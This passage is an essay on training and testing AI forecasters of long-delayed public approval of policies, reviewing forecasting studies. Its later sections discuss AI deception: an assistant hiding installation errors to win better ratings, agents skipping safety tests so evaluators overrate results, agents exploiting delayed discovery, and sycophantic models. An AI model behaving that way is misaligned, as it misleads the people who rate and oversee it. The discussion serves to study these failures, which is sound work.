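Frequent retraining can introduce errors. If the latest year's verdicts get too much weight, a temporary shift in public opinion during a recession can look like a lasting one. A model trained mainly on new one-year verdicts can also lose what it learned from the scarcer ten-year ones, so each round of retraining should include the old verdicts again.

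Retraining also complicates the check on revisions. If the forecast for a charge rises from 0.50 to 0.62 after a year, the one-year poll may have caused the rise, or the new version of the model may be more optimistic. Developers can separate the two by running the old version on the new evidence. They also need to save every forecast, with its date and model version, before any retraining, so that someone can score the 2027 forecasts in 2037.

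### Language models trained on outcomes

In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained language models to forecast by rewarding them for accuracy once the answer was known. The model reads about a question, writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability. After the event, the training program scores the forecast, often with the Brier score, negated so that higher is better, and makes the kinds of reasoning that scored well more likely. *Future-as-Label* (2026) presents this as a way to extend training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, to questions whose answers become known only later. It reports substantial gains in accuracy and calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time.

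*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier improvements of 5 to 10 per cent in the Brier score from such training. It also warns that, after enough training, models can drift towards forecasts near 0 or 100 per cent. This is probably because a model that sees the same questions many times can memorise their outcomes. A proper score penalises false certainty, but once the outcomes are memorised, certain forecasts score best on the training set. With only 800 ten-year verdicts, developers will be tempted to reuse them many times. Stopping training early, as the paper suggests, should help.

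In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model on more than 2,100 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, using each question once. The model could search the web for evidence published before each question's cutoff. Training improved its calibration by 30 to 40 per cent and taught it to search less, with 2.25 attempts per question instead of 3.8. On 265 test questions it scored 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a larger commercial model, at about 5 per cent of the cost. The difference in score is too small to mean anything, but matching the larger model so cheaply is impressive. The result also suggests that a couple of thousand real outcomes can be enough to improve a model that already knows a great deal.

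The training method in *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to a verdict schedule. The model forecasts the same event on several dates before it resolves, searching for new evidence each time, and each forecast is scored against the eventual outcome. This cut the Brier score by about 14 per cent on each of two benchmarks, and the researchers attribute the gains to the use of several dates, based on their comparisons. For the driving charge, a single ten-year verdict could likewise train the forecasts from launch day, year one and every year after that. Scoring ten forecasts against the same poll would teach the model how to use evidence at different stages, but it would still provide the outcome of only one charge.

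Training can also run continuously. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 questions a day, records a model's predictions and updates the model when the answers arrive. Three open-source models improved over successive days of training. By comparison, the research group would get fewer than 2,000 ten-year verdicts in a decade.

Developers could therefore start with a model trained on many quickly resolved events, then train it on one-year verdicts and finally on the few ten-year ones. The early stages should teach it to find good evidence and avoid overconfidence, and there is no obvious reason those skills would not carry over to policies. They can't teach it how people come to feel about a road charge after paying it for ten years, because questions that resolve within days don't contain that information.

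## Testing whether models can forecast later approval

A forecaster that does well on quick questions and early polls could still be useless at predicting approval ten years out, and its training scores won't show this. Developers can check with a temporal holdout, in which they give the model only data from before a chosen date and have it predict the verdicts people gave after that date.

### What a fair test needs

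The chosen date has to limit the model's training text as well as the polls in its prompt, because a model that has read about a poll can recall the result. Developers should also split their data into training and test sets by the date of the verdict, not by policy. Suppose 200 policies receive verdicts in 2038, and developers train on half of them and test on the other half. If a recession that year lowers approval of every policy, the model will learn about the drop from the training half, and its forecasts, supposedly made in 2028, will seem to have anticipated the recession.

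A model's forecasts should be compared with simple baselines, because an average error of 4 points is poor if approval rarely moves by more than 3. A "nothing changes" baseline repeats the last poll, and a trend baseline extends the line through earlier polls. A useful test also has to include periods in which opinion moved. In Stockholm, the yes share among people with an opinion on the congestion charge fell from 43 per cent in 2004 to 34 just before the trial, then jumped to 53 in April 2006. A forecast that repeated the last poll would have been 19 points out, and one that continued the downward trend would have been worse. From 2007 to 2010 the share rose only from 65 to 67 per cent, so repeating the last poll would have been 2 points out, and a model would have had little room to improve on it.

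Developers can summarise the comparison in a skill score:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average error ÷ baseline's average error)

If the forecaster is off by 6 points on average and the baseline is off by 8, the skill is 0.25. A skill of 0 means that the forecaster is only as accurate as the baseline, and a negative skill means that it is less accurate.

Without a baseline, a forecaster can look excellent while missing every change. Here are its forecasts for four imaginary policies:

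| Policy | Last poll | Forecast for year ten | Verdict in year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving charge | 20% | 20% | 26% |
| Parking permits | 40% | 40% | 34% |
| New tram line | 60% | 60% | 66% |
| Free school meals | 80% | 80% | 74% |

The forecasts are off by 6 points on average, and their correlation with the verdicts is 0.96 because approval differs far more between policies than it changed for any one of them. But approval changed in all four cases and the forecaster never predicted a change, so its skill score is 0, meaning it did no better than assuming that nothing changes. Developers should therefore score the predicted change as well as the predicted level, and check the direction and size of the change separately.

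Researchers should also report the average error for each delay separately. If 2,600 one-year forecasts are off by 4 points on average and 800 ten-year forecasts are off by 15, the overall average is 6.6, which makes the ten-year forecasts look much better than they are.

Forecasts for groups and for individuals also need separate scores. Suppose 60 per cent of residents will approve of the driving charge. A forecaster that gives every resident a 60 per cent chance of approving gets the city's overall approval rate exactly right but doesn't distinguish supporters from opponents. That may be enough for a mayor, but not for someone who wants to know which residents the charge will upset.

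A ten-year test also needs more verdicts than it might seem. If developers hold back the latest year's 200 ten-year verdicts, and any two have a correlation of 0.05, the 200 are worth about 18 independent ones. Suppose the gap between the forecaster's error and the baseline's varies from policy to policy with a standard deviation of 10 points. The margin of error on the average gap is then

1.96 × 10 / √18 ≈ 4.6 points

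so a forecaster that beat the baseline by 4 points might just have been lucky. The margin would be smaller if a recession threw off the forecaster and the baseline by the same amount, since the shared error would cancel out.

### American attitudes since 1972

*Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) comes closest to this test. It uses the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans many of the same questions since 1972. Ghenis gave language models a question and its past results, told them what year to imagine it was, and asked them to predict the percentage in a later year. The baselines included repeating the last value, extending a straight line, and two standard statistical methods. On past data, the models outperformed the statistical methods by a factor of 2.2.

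That result may overstate how well the models forecast, because they could have read about many of the surveys they were predicting. In one of the tests, an older OpenAI model, whose training text ended in September 2021, predicted 16 attitudes in 2024 from results up to 2010. Its predictions were off by 6.4 points on average, compared with 9.2 for repeating the 2010 figure, which is a skill of 0.30. It also predicted the right direction for 14 of the 15 attitudes that changed.

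The model usually predicted far too little movement, with a median of about a quarter of the real change. The share of Americans who would allow abortion for any reason rose from 44 to 60 per cent, but the model predicted 46. This forecast nominally covered 14 years, but the model's training text included the first 11.

Ghenis then asked GPT-4o, whose training text ended in October 2023, to predict the results of two questions from a survey carried out between April and December 2024. The share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations had risen from 13 per cent in 1990 to 62 in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69 per cent for 2024, with a 90 per cent chance of a result between 66 and 72, but the result was 55. A forecast that repeated the 2021 figure would have missed by about 7 points, half of GPT-4o's error. On legalising marijuana, the model predicted 73 per cent and the result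 was 68.5. Both results fell outside the model's stated ranges.

The survey had moved from in-person interviews to a mixture of methods in 2021, and then mostly to the web. People may answer sensitive questions more candidly online, so Ghenis cautions that the new method may explain some of the fall. It probably doesn't explain most of it, because the figure was still 61 per cent in 2022, when the survey was already mostly online, and nearly all of the fall came after that. Population turnover doesn't explain the fall either, because acceptance fell by 10 points among people aged 18 to 29. A forecaster that expected younger generations to keep raising acceptance would have made the same mistake as GPT-4o.

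Ghenis argues that the fall may be a temporary fluctuation and that the 48-year rise matters more for long forecasts. That could be right, but a test needs a rule, fixed in advance, for how long a change must last before it counts. Otherwise developers can dismiss any reversal they missed as noise. The next check is GPT-4o's prediction that acceptance will recover to 66 per cent by 2030, with an 80 per cent chance of a result between 57 and 75. Ghenis widened the model's ranges to fit the 2024 results, because its original 80 per cent ranges for that year contained the result only 59 per cent of the time.

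### Changes across countries

Two larger studies tested whether models can even describe changes that have already happened. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) took survey questions that pollsters had asked in the same country in an early and a late year, and had six models predict the spread of answers in each year. They collected 10,360 of these early-late pairs from 72 countries, covering 1985 to 2022. To avoid testing models on countries they had no information about, the team kept, for each model, only the three quarters of questions and countries on which its undated answers were closest to a real survey.

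Even so, the models mostly failed to distinguish between the two years. In pairs where opinion had moved, both of a model's predictions were closest to the same year's survey 80 to 87 per cent of the time, and each was closest to its own year's survey only 9 to 15 per cent of the time. Depending on the model, 10 to 56 per cent of these pairs received identical predictions for both years. When the models did predict a change, it was usually too small, and they captured a smaller fraction of larger changes. They also predicted noticeable change in about a third of the cases where there had been almost none.

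The results on democracy show why a good score for predicting the level of opinion can mislead. When opinion about democracy had stayed stable, the models got both years about right 71 per cent of the time. When it had shifted a lot, they did so only 17 per cent of the time. For large shifts, they got the direction right about half the time on democracy and social inequality, no better than chance, compared with 82 to 94 per cent of the time on family and life priorities. This is discouraging because a fight over a driving charge is more like the political questions.

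Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The researchers used World Values Survey answers to place 40 countries on a map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with security to a concern with self-expression. The average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map. When given only a country's name, the models placed it an average of 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest position, which is fairly accurate.

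However, the models' answers reflected out-of-date opinion. The survey that best matched them was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one, depending on the model, and adding the latest survey's year to the prompt hardly changed this. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) found that models match contemporary opinion better than opinion from earlier surveys. Both findings can be true, because answers that are several years out of date can still be closer to today's opinion than to opinion in 2005.

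In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced 45 to 68 per cent of the shift. In six other countries, values had reversed direction. Four models were tested on these six, and they produced a sharp turn at the right time in seven of the 24 cases. Daryani and colleagues counted only four of the seven as successes, because in the other three the country's values turned but barely moved.

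The researchers also tested whether the models could predict when each country had changed. Most countries had drifted the same way, towards secular values and self-expression, so a model could get the direction right by predicting that drift for every country. The researchers shuffled each model's predicted changes between periods. If a model had correctly predicted that a country changed mainly between 2005 and 2012, shuffling should make its predictions worse. Only Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash passed every version of this test.

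Neither study tested forecasting, because all the surveys had already been conducted. The studies also didn't give the models earlier poll results, which might have improved their predictions. But the models' failures make it hard to rely on a language model's general knowledge to predict how approval will change. A forecaster needs past polls and training on how polls tend to change.

### Training on earlier surveys

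In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained open-source models to predict how groups of people would answer survey questions years later. They divided respondents to the World Values Survey by sex, age, education and income into 28 groups in China and 23 in the United States. For each group and question, they took the most common answer in three rounds of the survey, roughly five or six years apart. They trained the models to predict the second round from the first, then had them predict the third from the second. One version also received the three recent news events most relevant to the question.

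On questions that had also appeared in training, Qwen3-14B scored 60 per cent for Chinese groups with no history, 71 after training with past answers and 82 with news events as well. For American groups it scored 52, 68 and 78. The scores also depended on which events were used. In a comparison without the extra training, scores for Chinese groups were 67 per cent with past answers alone and 72 with well-chosen events, but only 50 with random ones.

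It is unclear how much of this is forecasting. The trained models saw the group's previous answer and the no-history version did not, so a model could have gained a lot by copying that answer. The main results don't include a baseline that just repeats it. ChronoCulture's figures suggest that such a baseline would be hard to beat. The most common answer stayed the same in 68 per cent of the pairs where opinion had shifted and in 91.5 per cent of the others, so repeating the old answer would have been right about 74 per cent of the time, often over much longer gaps than six years. This isn't directly comparable with the 82 per cent score, because Pi and colleagues gave partial credit on some questions and studied smaller groups, but a model could reach that score while correctly predicting very little change.

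The most common answer is also a bad target for a forecaster of approval. In an example from Saha and colleagues, the share of people in Bangladesh calling army rule "very bad" fell from 70 per cent in 1996 to 39 per cent in 2018. "Very bad" was still the most common answer, so a forecaster scored only on predicting that answer would not have been penalised for missing the change.

### The 2024 American election

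Models can also get the level wrong, even for people whom the press covers every day. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used a record of questions put to AI models almost daily during the 2024 presidential campaign. The models had to predict what share of voters would tell exit pollsters they had a favourable opinion of each candidate. The researchers compared these predictions with five national polls from July to October.

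All nine model configurations that gave usable answers overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability. Their median prediction was about 60 per cent, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polls, while GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted well over 80. Errors for Donald Trump were smaller, mostly 5 to 10 per cent, and their direction depended on the poll. Internet access didn't consistently help, although it should have let the models look up the polls.

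Part of the error could arise because the models were predicting the answers of people who would vote, while three of the five polls asked all adults. But that difference can't explain a prediction of more than 80 per cent when the polls showed opinion almost evenly divided. These models are now old, and the questions were simple and not designed to get the best forecast from them. The result is still a reason to check a forecaster separately on each side of a political dispute, because overestimates of approval for one party's policies and underestimates for the other's could cancel out in the average.

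### Predicting one person's satisfaction

A forecaster trained on a panel's verdicts could try to predict how each member will judge a policy. Two studies suggest that this is difficult even without a delay. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a tool that writes research reports tailored to the reader's interests. In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer scientists gave 1,044 judgments on the tool's profile of them, its suggestions and its reports. They were satisfied 73 per cent of the time.

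The researchers then asked four language models to predict these judgments. For each output that someone disliked, they added two that the same person liked, so always guessing "satisfied" would be right two thirds of the time. None of the models did better than that guess, although they saw the same material as the user, along with six examples. People were satisfied with 73 per cent of outputs overall, so a forecast of that rate would have been exactly right for the group, even though the models failed to beat the simple guess on individual judgments. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts, or a model trained on more judgments, might do better.

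The second study suggests that people's complaints contain information that models lack. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise faulty answers twice, once with the user's complaint and once without it. A stronger model then judged which revision was better. In real conversations where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34 per cent of the time when a larger model had written it and 54 per cent when a smaller one had.

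Those two figures are uncertain, because a model also decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and its decisions agreed only weakly with human checks. The evidence is stronger for answers in which the researchers had planted an error, because there the model's decisions agreed well with people's. On those answers, the judge chose the corrected version 55 per cent of the time for the larger model and 81 per cent for the smaller one, so it often failed to recognise a real correction. Because the judge could also declare a tie, random guessing wouldn't necessarily have scored 50 per cent.

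A city's equivalent of the complaint might be a resident's report that the driving charge has made it harder to visit a relative in hospital. No model could have this information on the day the city adopts the charge. More training may help a model estimate how many residents will have such complaints, but the model still can't identify every one.

### Why immediate reactions are easier

Models do much better at predicting the average result of a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly give people different messages or scenarios and then ask what they think. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) found that the effects GPT-4 predicted had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects.

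This is strong evidence that a model can learn what moves people, but a correlation is a poor guide to whether the predicted effects are the right size. If three messages raise support by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is a perfect 1, though every prediction is four times too large. A council could still use these predictions to choose between three leaflets, because it needs only the order, but not to find out whether a leaflet will bring approval above 50 per cent.

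An immediate reaction is easier to predict for several reasons. The model reads the same message as the participants, so it has most of what they will base their answers on. Nothing happens between the message and the question. Both groups in the experiment live through the same economy and scandals, so these largely cancel out when researchers subtract one group's answers from the other's. Averaging over hundreds of people also removes most of the individual differences that the models failed to predict in the study of research reports.

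Nearly all of these advantages disappear when the model has to forecast a verdict ten years away. In 2005, a model could have predicted how people in Stockholm would respond to a leaflet about the congestion charge, but their answers in 2011 also depended on years of politics that had not happened yet. The experimental results may be most useful for forecasting the first verdict after launch, or for comparing two versions of a policy that will face the same later events.

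### Models against expert forecasters

Some of this difficulty is common to all forecasting, so it helps to compare models with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores predictions about events that haven't happened yet. In an earlier round, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'.

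The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that those people worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters usually forecast better and update more when they work in teams. The company also suspects that the AI systems copy prediction-market prices. Dominus (2026) tested this in *The Copier Line* with a baseline that simply copies the market price. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, none clearly beat the market price they had received, and 442 did worse.

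A contest with fresh human forecasts produced much the same result as ForecastBench. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant, compared with 20 in the second quarter of 2025. So the best systems are now about level with expert humans on ordinary questions that resolve within months. These live results are better evidence than tests on old questions, which *AI forecasting in 2026* treats as unreliable because information about the answers so often leaks in.

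Questions about a policy are harder because they are conditional. A council wants to know how approval would change if it did or didn't adopt the driving charge. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems were improving but still behind superforecasters, though the experts had no up-to-date measurement.

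Even a correct conditional forecast may not answer the council's question, because the cities that adopt driving charges tend to be the ones where people will accept them. Researchers can't rerun a city to check. Alexander describes a plan to test causal forecasts in the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. Success in the game would show that a system can forecast the effects of a decision, but not that it can forecast whether residents will approve of a policy.

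The best human and AI forecasters can also underestimate how much will change. Alexander notes that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2026, after these forecasters had put the chance of that at only 5 per cent in the summer.

Much less is known about how accurately people forecast over long periods. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. Long-range forecasts can therefore reflect real knowledge, but how much depends heavily on the subject. Both subjects also change slowly, which made them easier to forecast than approval of a policy, which can move 19 points in a few months.

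The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored predictions that 169 people made in 2022 about risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. On 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. None of this shows how well anyone, human or AI, can predict whether people will approve of a policy ten years later.

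### Which delays remain untested

These opinion tests extend at most about three years past the end of a model's training text, from September 2021 to the 2024 General Social Survey. GPT-4o's forecasts for that survey reached 6 to 14 months past the end of its training text. The comparisons across countries cover gaps of up to several decades, but the models' training text could have covered every year in them. No study appears to have compared a model's forecasts of approval for a particular policy at one month, one year and ten years with real polls.

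Researchers can use old models to test long-range forecasts without waiting. Ghenis suggests using models such as GPT-2, released in 2019, for forecasts of five to ten years. The dated models that He and colleagues built would allow even longer forecasts, since the earliest version's training text ends in 1999. The 2005 version could forecast Stockholm's polls up to 2013. Results from one city would prove little, so researchers would need old polls on hundreds of policies, including some that governments later repealed.

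These old models are weak, and their ten-year forecasts would probably be poor. Researchers could still measure how skill changes with delay by having the same model forecast approval of the same policies at every delay. If its skill score relative to a forecast of no change were 0.3 at one year and 0.25 at ten, long forecasts would look worth pursuing with a stronger model. If the score fell from 0.3 to 0, good one-year scores would be no reason to trust the ten-year forecasts.

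## Predicting evaluators or serving what they value

An AI forecaster could predict every later poll correctly and still be a bad guide to which policies deserve adoption. People sometimes approve of policies that harmed them, and because developers score the forecaster on how well it predicts people's judgments, the correct forecast in those cases is approval.

To keep the two questions apart, call a policy good if its evaluators would approve of it knowing everything it had done, and harmful otherwise. This definition keeps the evaluators' values and removes only their ignorance. Under a proper scoring rule, the best forecast is the chance that people will approve, which differs from the chance that the policy is good:

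P(approved) − P(good) = P(harmful but approved) − P(good but rejected)

If 15 per cent of road schemes are harmful but win approval, and 5 per cent are good but don't, a perfect forecaster of approval will give predictions that average 10 percentage points higher than the share of schemes that are good. If both figures are 10 per cent, the average prediction will equal the share of good schemes, even though voters have misjudged a fifth of all schemes.

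Random mistakes, such as a few residents ticking the wrong box by accident, do little damage because no model can learn who will make them. Systematic mistakes are a problem because a model can learn the pattern. For example, residents may notice that their street is quieter but not that pollution has seeped into the groundwater. Outcome bias and the other biases of retrospective judgment are also systematic.

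### Two models that agree on every training case

Suppose developers train two models on verdicts on policies after ten years. One, the benefit model, has learned to recognise policies that do good, and the other, the appearance model, has learned to recognise those that will look good to residents. The first three policies in this table are training cases, and the road surface is a new case.

| Policy | What it did | What residents knew by year ten | Benefit model | Appearance model | Verdict |
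|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving charge | Sped up the buses | Faster buses | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Waste incinerator | Filled the streets with smoke | Smoke | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Free school meals | Fed hungry children | Better-fed children | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Quiet road surface | Cut noise, polluted the groundwater | Less noise | Reject | Approve | Approve |

Residents approve of the road surface because nobody tests the wells. The appearance model, unlike the benefit model, predicted this approval. The developers could not have told which model they had from its scores on the three training cases.

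Adding policies like the road surface to the training data makes things worse, because they are labelled "approve". Suppose both models always give a 90 per cent chance to the verdict they expect. A correct forecast then has a Brier score of 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. If 8 of the 800 ten-year verdicts are on policies with hidden harm, the appearance model averages 0.010 and the benefit model 0.018. Training would push a model towards judging by appearances, although 99 per cent of the labels are right.

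Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the same problem with an AI that guards a diamond. A model predicts what a security camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people choose the series whose footage looks best. But the footage would also look fine if someone had swapped the diamond for a fake. So developers train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" on examples that people have labelled.

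Training could produce either a direct translator, which reports what the prediction model has inferred about the room, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the footage would say. The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, but the human simulator matches people's labels better whenever the footage fools them.

Christiano and colleagues treat a human simulator as a failure, but a verdict forecaster is supposed to simulate people. It works properly when it predicts that residents will like the road surface. A council goes wrong if it reads "70 per cent will approve" as "this is probably a good idea".

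One remedy is to get labels from someone who knows the truth. In the diamond example, a trusted person tampers with the vault in ways that fool other people, then labels the results. For the road surface, an engineer who has tested the wells could provide the labels, and a model that copied the residents' judgments would then lose points. Christiano and colleagues object that training might only produce a simulator of a better-informed person, who would still miss any harm that no human could detect. This objection is serious if the aim is to control an AI far more capable than people, but the engineer's labels would still be a big improvement for a city, since engineers know how to find pollution in groundwater.

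They worry less about mistakes in the labels, which they think developers can reduce. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, and recheck surprising labels that have a large influence on the model. But they set a very high standard, saying that if an honest reporter needs 10,000 examples, it can tolerate only an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. By the same reasoning, a set of 800 ten-year verdicts should contain no systematic mistakes, which is far more than anyone can expect of public opinion.

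### What evaluators can't see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns when people see only part of what happened. Their evaluator looks at the visible evidence, forms a belief about what lay behind it, and gives a rating equal to the average value under that belief:

rating = sum of (evaluator's probability for each possibility × its value)

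Standard RLHF treats the evaluator's rating as the true value. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the assistant may have skipped it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error. If the user is trusting enough, hiding a failure earns a better rating than showing it.

The road surface works the same way. Say it is worth 3 to residents if the groundwater stays clean and −7 if it doesn't, and the old surface is worth 1. The new surface has in fact polluted the wells. If the city tests them and publishes the results, residents rate the surface −7. If it never tests, and residents think there is a 10 per cent chance of pollution, they rate it

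0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−7) = 2

An agent rewarded with these ratings would lay the new surface and skip the tests. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent earns a higher rating by making people overestimate the result.

More suspicious residents would avoid that problem. If they thought the chance of pollution was 30 per cent, they would rate the untested surface 0 and the agent would keep the old one. But their suspicion makes things worse when the agent knows the water is clean. Suppose testing would reduce the new surface's value to residents by 1 point. Without tests, the surface is worth 3 but they rate it 0. With tests, it is worth 2 and they rate it 2, so the agent has the tests done. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the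 next week. They prove that if the same events always produce the same visible evidence, any behaviour that ratings wrongly favour over the best one must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

Developers who knew what evaluators believed could try to infer their values from their ratings. In four small simulated cases where standard RLHF chose the wrong action, this correction found the right one in three, although Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three to luck. The correction can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose residents think there is a 10 per cent chance that their water is polluted. They would rate the untested surface 2 if they valued clean water at 3 and polluted water at −7, but also if they valued both at 2 and so didn't mind pollution at all. Developers can't distinguish these cases by collecting more ratings of the same kind, but they can by using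 ratings from a town that discovered its pollution. One audit can therefore improve forecasts for many places that were never audited.

### Following people's expectations or their values

So far the residents' ignorance has looked like a defect to correct. Abram Demski has argued that an AI should often respect what people believe as well as what they want. He contrasts two ways to choose an action. An agent that follows the human's expectations maximises

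sum of (human's probability of each outcome × human's value for it)

while an agent that has learned the human's values maximises

sum of (AI's probability of each outcome × human's value for it)

Suppose residents think there is a 10 per cent chance that the new road surface will pollute the wells, and the AI thinks the chance is 60 per cent. The new surface scores 2 by the residents' expectations and −3 by the AI's, compared with 1 for the old surface. An agent that follows the residents' expectations would choose the new surface, while one that applies their values to its own estimate would protect them by keeping the old one.

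Demski's case for following expectations comes from the opposite kind of disagreement. If residents put the chance of pollution at 50 per cent and the AI puts it at 5 per cent, the surface scores −2 by their estimate and 2.5 by the AI's, so the agent that has learned their values would lay it despite their objections. If there is no time to test who is right, Demski thinks the AI should hold back, because people have good reason not to want an AI to act on beliefs they can't trust.

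A critic replied that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy its owner the ticket, even if the owner would have said no. Demski answered that an owner who thinks the AI is reliable about lotteries will want it to buy the ticket, and one who doesn't will reasonably object. This lets the AI act on its knowledge to the extent that people trust it. Demski accepts that people can be wrong about which systems to trust.

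An agent rewarded for predicted late approval does something in between. The forecaster's beliefs determine what it expects to happen and what residents will find out, but the residents' own beliefs on polling day determine how they will judge it. Take the 60 per cent chance of pollution again, with a 50 per cent chance that any pollution comes to light within ten years. The expected rating is

0.3 × (−7) + 0.7 × 2 = −0.7

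so the agent keeps the old surface. If the chance of discovery is only 10 per cent, the expected rating is about 1.5 and the agent lays the new one. The pollution is equally likely in both cases. The only thing that changed is whether residents would hear about it.

### Verdicts without an end date

Prometheus hoped to deal with hidden harm by having people keep judging a policy indefinitely, so that there is no final verdict after which deception becomes completely safe. The argument has some force against a system that behaves well only until a known deadline. But the appearance model's error doesn't depend on a deadline. The model repeats the residents' mistake because its training labels contain it, and another century of verdicts from residents who never test their wells would add more of the same labels.

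The argument also assumes that harm comes to light if people wait long enough, which is sometimes true. If hidden pollution has a 5 per cent chance of discovery every year, there is a 60 per cent chance that it is still hidden after ten years but only 8 per cent after fifty. Late verdicts would then be much better than early ones. But people usually lose interest in old policies. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that, there is an 81 per cent chance that nobody ever finds out, however long the polling goes on.

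People may not be able to recognise harm done to them, even when it is large. In the 1930s the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study began assigning boys in Massachusetts to a programme similar to modern mentoring. Northeastern University's *Cambridge Somerville Youth Study* explains that the researchers put 650 boys into matched pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would take part. They later reduced the group to 506. Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* reports that a follow-up 30 years after the programme found that men who had taken part were significantly more likely than the others to have committed two or more crimes, and to have symptoms of alcoholism or signs of mental illness.

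Yet about two thirds of the participants traced for that follow-up felt that the programme had helped them, according to NZ Skeptics, and most remembered their counsellors fondly. Some may have been right, since a programme can do harm on average and still help many people. But none of them could compare his life with the one he would have had without a counsellor. A forecaster trained on the participants' 30-year verdicts would have learned that the programme was a success. The 30-year follow-up revealed harm that earlier ones had missed, but only because there was a comparison group.

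That comparison also depended on old records. Joan McCord, who led the later follow-up, located records for 480 of the 506 men. She also needed the list of who won each coin toss, a kind of record that most policies don't have. Without that list, the harm would have been almost impossible to detect, even if every man had still been alive and willing to talk.

People also have to remain able to judge. Within about five years, many Stockholm residents had lost track of what their congestion charge did to traffic, and Prometheus worried that people's judgment would gradually decline. Without an end date, verdicts would continue even if people's judgment declined or an agent tried to influence future evaluators.

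Finally, the penalty for exposure has to outweigh the reward from deception. Suppose an agent gains 1 point a year for twenty years by hiding the pollution, then loses 20 points when someone finds it in year fifty. If each year's reward counts 5 per cent less than the previous year's, the gains are worth about 12 points on the day of adoption and the loss only 1.5. By year fifty, the developers will probably have replaced the agent. Continuing the verdicts indefinitely leaves the agent no obvious date to wait for, but most of the protection has to come from people discovering deception early.

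### Hindsight as the best signal available

Defenders of hindsight approval can accept these objections and ask what would be better. They argue that people can only learn whether a policy was good by judging it, and that if a model overruled their considered verdict, people would still have to check the model. They add that an AI acting as people will later endorse should be no more dangerous than letting people decide without AI, since they would make the same mistakes on their own.

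Christiano and colleagues have some sympathy with this view. They sketch a way to define an AI's goals in which a person asks the AI simple questions about possible versions of themselves one day ahead, such as whether each has eaten and is safe, and then chooses which version to trust. The chosen version does the same for the following day, and so on, until someone is wise enough to judge the distant future. Small errors could build up along the chain, but Christiano and colleagues note that people already run this risk, because today's choices shape who they will be tomorrow. In their sketch, unlike in Prometheus's proposal, the people who judge a possible future don't live in it, so an AI gains nothing by making its inhabitants easy to please.

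The defenders' reply is a good argument against replacing people's judgment with a model's opinion of what is good for them, but it does little to justify leaving people uninformed. Residents who have seen the well tests have the same values as before, and they can also give a verdict. The comparison with deciding without AI is doubtful too. A council working alone might choose a plan with hidden harm by chance, but a council that searches thousands of plans for the highest predicted approval is more likely to pick one that looks better than it is.

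### People who prefer flattery

There is good evidence that people's ratings can favour behaviour that harms their judgment. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were. On average, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

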